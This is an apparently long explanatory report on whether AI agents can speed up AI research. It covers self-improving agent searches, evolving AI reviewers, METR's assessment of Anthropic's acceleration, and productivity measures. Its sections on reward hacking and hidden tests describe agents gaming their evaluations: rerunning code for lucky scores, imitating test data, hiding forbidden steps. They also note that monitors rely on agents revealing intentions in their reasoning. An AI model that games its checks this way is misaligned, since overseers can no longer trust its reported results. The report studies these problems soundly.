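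One of the two, AIDE85, cut its prompts to a sixteenth of their former size and used the savings to run more search steps. It also chose which line of attempts to extend using a rule that Weco's team had not implemented before.

Those results show that an agent can improve another agent. Recursive self-improvement also requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements. Weco tested this by putting the other strong version, AIDE47, in charge of the outer loop. Progress levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the final result was not significantly better. Needing fewer steps saves money, but Weco does not claim to have reached "ignition", its term for the stage at which the loop keeps gaining strength. The improved agents also have more complicated code, some of which does nothing, so people find them harder to maintain than the version Weco's staff wrote.

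### How an agent exhausts a fixed evaluator

In all these experiments, people chose the test before the agent started work, and an agent can improve until such a test no longer separates better versions from worse ones. Suppose a benchmark has 200 coding tasks. The first version of an agent solves 100 of them and the next solves 120, so the loop keeps the second. Later versions solve 196, and the last four tasks turn out to have faulty answers. One new version might now be much better than another at long, difficult projects, but both score 196, so the loop stalls or picks between them by chance.

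Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, describes the test in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* as a ceiling that the agent cannot climb past. Once the agent has exhausted a test, a harder one helps for a while, but people have to write it. Some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no automatic test.

The method that Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, propose is to improve the evaluator during the search. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. When the agent's job is to write papers, the evaluator is an AI reviewer, and the search runs as follows:

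1. For a set period, one reviewer marks every paper. It stays fixed, so that all the marks from that period are comparable.
2. Meanwhile the search also creates rival reviewers. It tests them on a separate collection of papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it agrees with the human decisions better than the current reviewer does.
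4. The system deletes the marks that the old reviewer gave, because they came from a different standard. It keeps the agents and marks their work again when the search returns to them.

The system also has to avoid promoting an agent or a reviewer that was merely lucky. It first treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results and ranks each candidate by the value its true rate has a 95% chance of exceeding. With S successes and F failures, this value is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. A candidate with 9 successes in 10 attempts gets about 0.64, while one with 85 in 100 gets about 0.78. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw rate because there is much more evidence for it.

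An evolving reviewer helped even in programming, where tests already existed. On held-out tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, an agent from the Red Queen search passed 82.1%, against 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The Red Queen search used the ordinary tests and marks from an evolving code reviewer, and it kept finding better agents after the other search had levelled off. On a second coding benchmark the difference was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%.

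A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of the papers, up from 21.8%. This is weaker evidence of better research, because no person judged the papers and an AI judge can accept a paper that contains no sound result.

The method raises the limit but does not remove it. A reviewer that matched the human decisions perfectly would have nothing more to learn from them, and would have learned any mistakes in them too. Iacob and colleagues try to get past this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer accepted. In their experiment, this produced a reviewer that was equally strict with AI and human work. But it treats every one of those acceptances as a mistake, which will penalise good papers once agents start to write them. The University of Cambridge calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to learn how far it can go.

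### Reward hacking and hidden tests

An agent may find a way to cheat on a test well before exhausting it. In Prime Intellect's earlier contests, some agents abused the number of trial runs to get a lucky result past the statistical check. The company now requires eight runs with starting conditions that the agent can't change, and their average loss must beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand times. After the change, an AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports. Recursive had to remove minor hacks from the previous best NanoChat recipe before it could compare that recipe fairly with its own.

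AIDE² discourages cheating by choosing between research agents on a hidden set of scores. The agents could see a different set while they worked, so an agent that raised only the visible scores gained nothing. Without being instructed to prevent cheating, the outer loop added instructions against it, limits on what an agent could output, and a filter for suspiciously extreme results. Noqta reports that on a benchmark of chip code the loop had never used, the rate of reward hacking was 63% for the original agent, 42% for the version tuned by people, and 34% for AIDE85. A rate of 34% is still high, so a company using such an agent would have to check its gains by other means.

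Hidden tests also catch methods that work only on the test an agent can see, even when the agent has followed every rule. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Anthropic, gives an example. Agents running on Opus 4.8 designed extra training to correct faults in small models. One fault was obeying prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a document.

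One group of agents worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection. According to *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), an analysis of the study, their best training method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents had not seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. In the main experiment, agents worked with three to five benchmarks for each of ten faults, and their leading methods beat the untrained model on withheld tests for all ten.

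The study also found 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts. In the most common kind, an agent resubmitted the same code, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the test, or hid forbidden steps in their code. The true number may be higher, because the monitors relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, and later models may not reveal them.

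A hidden test loses some of its value once researchers use it to choose a method. If 20 methods are equally good and a noisy hidden test ranks them, the top score will be too high because only noise separates them. The researchers then need a fresh test to learn how good the chosen method is. Anthropic used its hidden benchmarks to pick methods for some follow-up work, so the only check that had played no part in the choice was a separate simulation of hostile conversations.

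In *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, Shantanu Jaiswal (2026) describes an agent that changed the reward used to train simulated robots to push a plug into a socket. Adding a final push raised the peak success rate from 0.78% to 1.17%. A deeper push then raised the reward further, but both measures of success fell. Jaiswal could see this only because he measured success separately from the reward.

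### Research questions without a score

Some questions in AI research have no score for an agent to raise, but even projects that companies present as open-ended often have one. In Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision, for example, agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

One alternative is to have agents write papers and submit them to a conference, but acceptance is a poor measure of research ability. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

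Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a method that avoids both problems. They gave an agent the central question of each of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and had one of the researchers who wrote it grade the result. Those researchers had worked on the questions for months, and the agents could not look up the answers.

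One question was whether researchers could break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, chips for experiments and full internet access. It could also call on several AI reviewers.

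On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, the first paper got a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faulty machines, and they read widely. The engineering went better than forecast. In a survey before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

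The problems began when the agents tested those ideas. The personality agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It spent the 110 hours left before its original deadline on a paper arguing that no approach of the kind could work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

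The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

These agents did not cheat, unlike those in many scored contests. They dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results honestly. They may just have had less opportunity to cheat, since there was no automatic score to exploit and the nearest equivalent would have been deceiving the reviewers.

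The study is small, and its design could have affected the outcome. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it. This agent found a better dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and again contributed nothing new. The repeat makes it less likely that a fault in one model or one set of tools explains the result.

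The more serious limit of the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is the age of the models. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its use for frontier AI research. In Prime Intellect's contest, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the strongest models the researchers could use in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about later ones. They plan to repeat it with newer models.

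Both agents had worked on questions that people had chosen. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that picks its own question after people describe the research area in one or two sentences. It took five papers from question to revised manuscript with no human input on the research. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, which has a lower bar than a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody compared those reviewers with human ones on the same task, so the marks are only a rough guide. But the low marks for novelty match what Prime Intellect found in a contest with a score.

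### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has studied a smaller kind of research judgement, the choice of what to do next. Its staff reviewed real sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. They gave several models the session up to that point and had each propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

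Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

Both figures are partly a result of how Anthropic chose the moments. Suppose two researchers are equally good and each makes some mistakes. The second would usually have done better at the moments when the first made a mistake, and worse at the moments when the first succeeded. So even if the model and the researchers were equally skilled, the model's win rate would be expected to be above half on the first set and below half on the second.

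A simple calculation gives a sense of what the two figures imply together. If every moment in a session belonged to one of the two kinds, and a share p of them were wrong turns, the model would win overall only when

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5,

which requires p to be above about 68%. Skilled researchers presumably don't take a wrong turn two times in three, so a lab that always followed the model's suggestion would probably do worse than one that followed its staff. The model could still be useful as a second opinion when a researcher is already stuck. Even the comparisons themselves are uncertain, because nobody carried out the model's proposals. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out and had to guess about the alternative.

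Both models faced the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. It suggests that models are getting better at seeing how to correct a researcher's mistake. Anthropic does not report a similar trend for moments when the researcher was right, though keeping to a good plan is just as much a part of research judgement.

### Whether training will supply research taste

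Anthropic suggests that models may acquire research taste as they did other skills they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny and keeping track of what other people believe. Jeff Clune, one of the computer scientists behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, similarly told Der Spiegel (2026) that self-improving AI is where image generation was ten years ago, and that the known obstacles all have solutions that need refining. In the same article, Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, said that the process still depends on people.

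The optimists already have evidence for some parts of research taste. In Prime Intellect's contest, the stronger models were much better at deciding which results to trust and when to go back to a rejected idea. Nobody has shown that they would behave the same way without a score, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked this habit of testing an idea properly before dropping it. More reasoning also helped in that study. In trial runs with reasoning turned off, the same model skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team did not send them to the graders.

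It is less clear how developers would score the rest. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI reviewers might work, since they consistently rejected the agents' weak papers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewers also seem to have been too generous. Most of the agents' own reviews were "weak reject" when the experts saw no case for acceptance, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Models were also too optimistic about research proposals on SoundnessBench.

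Developers could train reviewers on human decisions, as the Red Queen method does, but the NeurIPS experiment shows how noisy those decisions are. A model trained on them would learn what tired reviewers tend to like as well as what makes a good paper. It would also be slow to learn what matters most, the value of a research direction, because that may not be clear for years.

Training could plausibly make models good at choosing the next experiment well before it makes them good at choosing a research programme. Records of research sessions show within hours whether a step helped, and AI companies have enormous numbers of these records. The rise in Anthropic's next-step results fits this pattern, but two models are too few to establish it.

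Taste may also matter less when a good score is available. In its August study, Anthropic ran agents 30 times with a human researcher's proposal as a starting point and 30 times without one. The two groups ended up at about the same level. This suggests that when agents can easily make many attempts, the first idea has little effect on where they finish. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups had read the same review of existing research, and agents given a proposal could abandon it after trying it.

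Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from a long series of small improvements, with an occasional large idea years apart. If so, agents without much research taste could still do most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. Experiments on single tasks can't settle this, because it depends on how the companies building frontier models spend their time.

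## How much AI has sped up research at AI companies

Most evidence about how fast AI companies work comes from the companies themselves. Their figures measure four different things, and people often quote a large figure for one as if it applied to another. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in October 2026 that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR examined the company for eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments to run, and many experiments produce nothing worth keeping.

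### Four measures of speed

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | How much of the typing people have handed over | Whether the work finishes sooner |
| Output per person | How much code each person produces | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Labour uplift | How many times faster researchers work than they would without AI | Time spent waiting for chips |
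| Speed of capability progress | How fast new models improve | How much of the change AI caused |

These measures can give very different values for the same project. For example, a researcher might spend 10 hours writing a 1,000-line program and 10 hours planning the experiment and interpreting the results. The experiment runs for 20 hours, so the project takes 40 hours. With AI, the coding takes 2 hours and the program is 3,000 lines long, with 90% of it written by AI.

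The researcher's own work has fallen from 20 hours to 12, a labour uplift of about 1.7. The whole project takes 32 hours instead of 40, so it finishes 1.25 times as fast. Lines of code per hour have risen 3.75-fold. The effect on the company's models is probably smaller than any of these, since part of their improvement comes from larger training runs, which the faster project does not affect.

Labour uplift is the hardest of the four to define. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a strict test in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under this test, an uplift of 4 means that the company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A researcher who codes ten times faster but spends most of the week on other work falls well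 short of an uplift of 10.

### What Anthropic reports about its own staff

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low, because the attribution method misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files that ordinary software generates.

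This is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers no longer type most of their code, but weak evidence that research is faster. Code has become easier to produce everywhere. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year, but software has clearly not improved 14 times as fast.

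The typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The number had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. Anthropic calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to inflate the number.

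Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Customers benefit from such fixes, but Anthropic had not planned to spend four years on them, so the fixes did not bring its next model four years closer. People also have to check the extra code, and human review has become a bottleneck.

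Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the 8-fold increase in code still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa considered gives an uplift of more than 2-fold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the code is as concise. For example, if research output grew with the square root of the amount of code, 8 times the code would give 2.8 times the output. But if AI used twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code would be 4-fold, and output would only double.

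Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. Their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, so it should exclude work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought through the biases in their estimates. Greenblatt considers an uplift of 4 very unlikely under the stricter definition.

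METR (2026) also surveyed people about their use of AI. The median answer was that AI tools made them 3 times faster but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR expected this gap because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up most, including some they would not have bothered with before. When the same question wording was used for each date, respondents said AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

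All these estimates rely on people imagining how fast they would work without a tool they use every day. The 12-fold estimate from October is even weaker, because it comes from informal polls that Anthropic's staff answered by clicking emoji on the company's chat system. METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, citing its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options.

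### Trials that compare people with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems by measuring how long people take. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, allowing AI on some tasks but not others. AI made the developers about 20% slower, yet they believed it had sped them up. Anthropic cites METR's research on such misjudgements as a reason to doubt its own staff's estimates.

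That result describes the tools of early 2025 and no longer applies. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up. METR can't put a reliable number on the gain, though. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why:

- Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others left out tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. The tasks that remained were therefore ones where AI helped less, which makes the measured gain too small.
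- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up.
- Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR could not tell how much time they had spent on each task.

The first problem will get worse as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it have the strongest reason to refuse to work without it. METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to speed up a program that gives a trained model further training, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

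The pilot measures how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, not how much faster they work than without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, those with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as people with no AI. The task also has a clear score, so the pilot doesn't show how much Fable 5 helps a researcher decide what to work on.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

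A company's staff could work faster without its models improving faster, so METR also tried to measure the models' progress directly. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most thorough outside study of an AI company's pace so far.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic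 could turn down individual requests.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, puts Anthropic's version at about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. No model has to take every test. A statistical technique called item response theory estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, from whatever scores exist. In a common form of the technique, the expected score is

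expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a set to 1, one more unit of capability raises the score from 50% to 73%, and a model two units above the difficulty needs another unit to go from 88% to 95%. Near the top of a test, a few percentage points therefore count as a large gain in capability, and a few faulty questions can distort the result. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to this point.

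METR then plotted each model's capability against the date when most of Anthropic's staff could use it, or its release date for public models. It fitted one straight line to the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the time since. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
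| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Changing METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

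The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look faster.

Unreleased models pushed the estimate the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's own estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were added to the data. With public models alone, the scores could reflect a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a return to the old pace. The later models make that harder to believe, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace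 1.63 times the old one fits quite well.

METR's overall judgement, which was not unanimous, also draws on evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish. Nothing suggests that METR set out to find a large number. According to Mowshowitz, it had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The published analyses are better evidence of some acceleration than of any particular figure. A reader relying on them alone would have good reason to put the acceleration below 2.

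### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, it would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR says this guess is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

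Anthropic's staff don't agree on the cause either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. So far, AI mostly helps people with their research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

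A rival explanation is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale training of reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of short comments that the blogger has kept adding to since 2024, compares the two companies. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress showed no such break in 2024 but had a very similar one in late 2025.

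This fits METR's view of late 2025 but conflicts with its view of October 2026. If better training methods permanently raised Anthropic's pace, the company would have kept that pace without help from AI. If the methods gave only a temporary boost, something else must have kept the pace up, and AI assistance is a good candidate. METR had reasons for preferring the second explanation, but Anthropic redacted them, so outsiders can't judge them.

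Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has sped up the company's researchers but thinks METR gives it too much of the credit. Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule out faster growth in R&D compute, the computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which

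software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles the amount of labour and R&D compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If Anthropic also doubles its R&D compute, that contributes a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, and the two together double the pace. Labour is therefore credited with 55% of the acceleration and compute with 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 0.55 × 80% = 44% of the acceleration to AI, which is how Tadepalli arrives at a share below half.

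The extra chips also lower the labour uplift one should infer. In this model, doubling software progress takes a labour uplift of about 3.5 if R&D compute is fixed, but only 2 if compute grows in step. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, infers an uplift of perhaps 10 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a figure that partly reflects the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

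Tadepalli's argument depends on Anthropic having raised its R&D compute in proportion to the uplift, which nobody outside the company can check. Anthropic probably had the money to do so. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that its revenue is growing about tenfold a year and notes that revenue pays for compute. But experiments compete for chips with customers and with training the next flagship model, and the company may not have been able to buy new chips fast enough. If R&D compute grew more slowly than labour, more of the speedup is attributable to AI.

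The dispute is also partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made experiments easy to set up, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips. In that sense AI caused all of the gain, and METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli instead estimates how much of the gain would disappear if Anthropic had the same AI but no extra chips for research. That estimate is more useful to a government considering limits on R&D compute, the policy Tadepalli's argument favours.

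### What the index says about automatic benchmarks

AECI consists of tasks with clear goals and scores, so METR claims only that Anthropic is improving faster on "well-specified tasks". News reports often left out this qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

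If the argument for automatic benchmarks is right, abilities with good tests should improve faster as agents take over more of the work. AECI measures just those abilities, and it has accelerated, which fits this part of the argument. The acceleration is larger than anything METR found in public speed contests, which would make sense if the companies keep their best methods to themselves.

The index can't show that fields with automatic marking improve faster than fields without it, because it has no comparison group. It would rise at the same speed whether Anthropic's models were getting better at choosing research questions just as fast or not at all. The index may also be partly circular, because many of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own, and staff who use benchmarks to choose between training methods will tend to pick the methods that raise scores. Faster loops could then speed up progress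 on the index more than progress elsewhere.

Two weeks later, METR published tests of some less well-specified abilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured public models on a larger set of tasks, including longer and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially. But models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

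Designing a good evaluator is a central part of AI research, so the first of these failures limits what a fast loop can do by itself. However, the tests only show where models stood in late 2026. METR would have to repeat them on later models to learn how fast models are improving and whether judgement is falling further behind.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, Decrypt reported. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater investment.

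But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. The two statements can both be true if improvements are getting harder to find, since AI might then be doing a lot of work just to keep progress at its old pace. However, the interview gave no figures, so it is weak evidence compared with a measured trend. Google's index is also probably no more comparable with Anthropic's than the two companies' benchmarks are.

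OpenAI and Google have also published data on the length of task that their agents complete in everyday research, measured by how long the work would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with estimates from benchmark scores for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times the length that OpenAI observed and 41 times the length that Google observed. By the benchmark method, the best models available on 1 September should have managed tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply that the real figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

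Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts would predict. This is a strong reason not to treat benchmark results as a description of daily work, where goals are vaguer and nobody has prepared the task for automatic marking. The 80% standard is demanding, though, and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to meet the standard.

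Handing short tasks to agents can still speed up research a lot. A researcher who gives agents twenty 12-minute jobs a day saves up to four hours, even if a person has to set up and check each one. The OpenAI and Google data are therefore stronger evidence against agents running whole research projects than against AI speeding up researchers.

### Commercial interests and redactions

AI companies profit from the belief that their products multiply the work of skilled people. Anthropic could attract customers and investors by claiming that Claude is already helping to build better versions of itself. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's figures on code and productivity were self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after filing to go public. These are good reasons to discount the 8-fold and 4-fold figures further, although Anthropic attached caveats to each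 of them.

AI companies also have incentives to report smaller speedups, because a faster pace brings calls for regulation and Anthropic's own rules attach consequences to AI doubling the speed of progress. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It said it was less confident of this than before because its tests had begun to saturate.

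METR saw a private version of that report. Its central estimate, Brinsa writes, was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

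METR's assessment answers part of the objection about commercial motives, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities work.

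METR disclosed two possible sources of bias of its own. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. Naam calls the redactions "irresponsible" for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and thinks OpenAI has set a better standard by publishing data on how its agents perform in real research. McCandlish's argument is stronger for particular training methods, which a rival could copy, than for totals such as the growth in R&D compute. Publishing those totals would reveal much less about how Anthropic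 trains its models and would let outsiders test Tadepalli's explanation.

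## Whether a speed-up leads to further speed-ups

If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, the pace could now stay where it is, fall back or keep rising. A company that makes two years' worth of its old progress every year will make ten years' worth in five years if that pace holds. But if every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again, the first two years' worth takes a year, the next takes six months and the next takes three months. These intervals never add up to more than two years, so on paper progress would become infinite by the end of the second year.

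A real company would hit some limit long before then. The outcome also depends on how much progress it takes to raise the pace again. If each doubling of the pace took twice as much progress as the one before, every stage would last a full year and there would be no such explosion.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only when capabilities become infinite in finite time. They call it "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

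### Labour, chips and diminishing returns

Greenblatt's formula for the pace of software progress has two inputs:

pace ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers 4 times as fast and R&D compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If R&D compute also doubles, the total factor is 4^0.55 × 2^0.45, or about 2.9. The exponents are below 1 because each input partly limits the other. Faster researchers still have to wait for chips, and researchers must have ideas to test before they can use extra chips.

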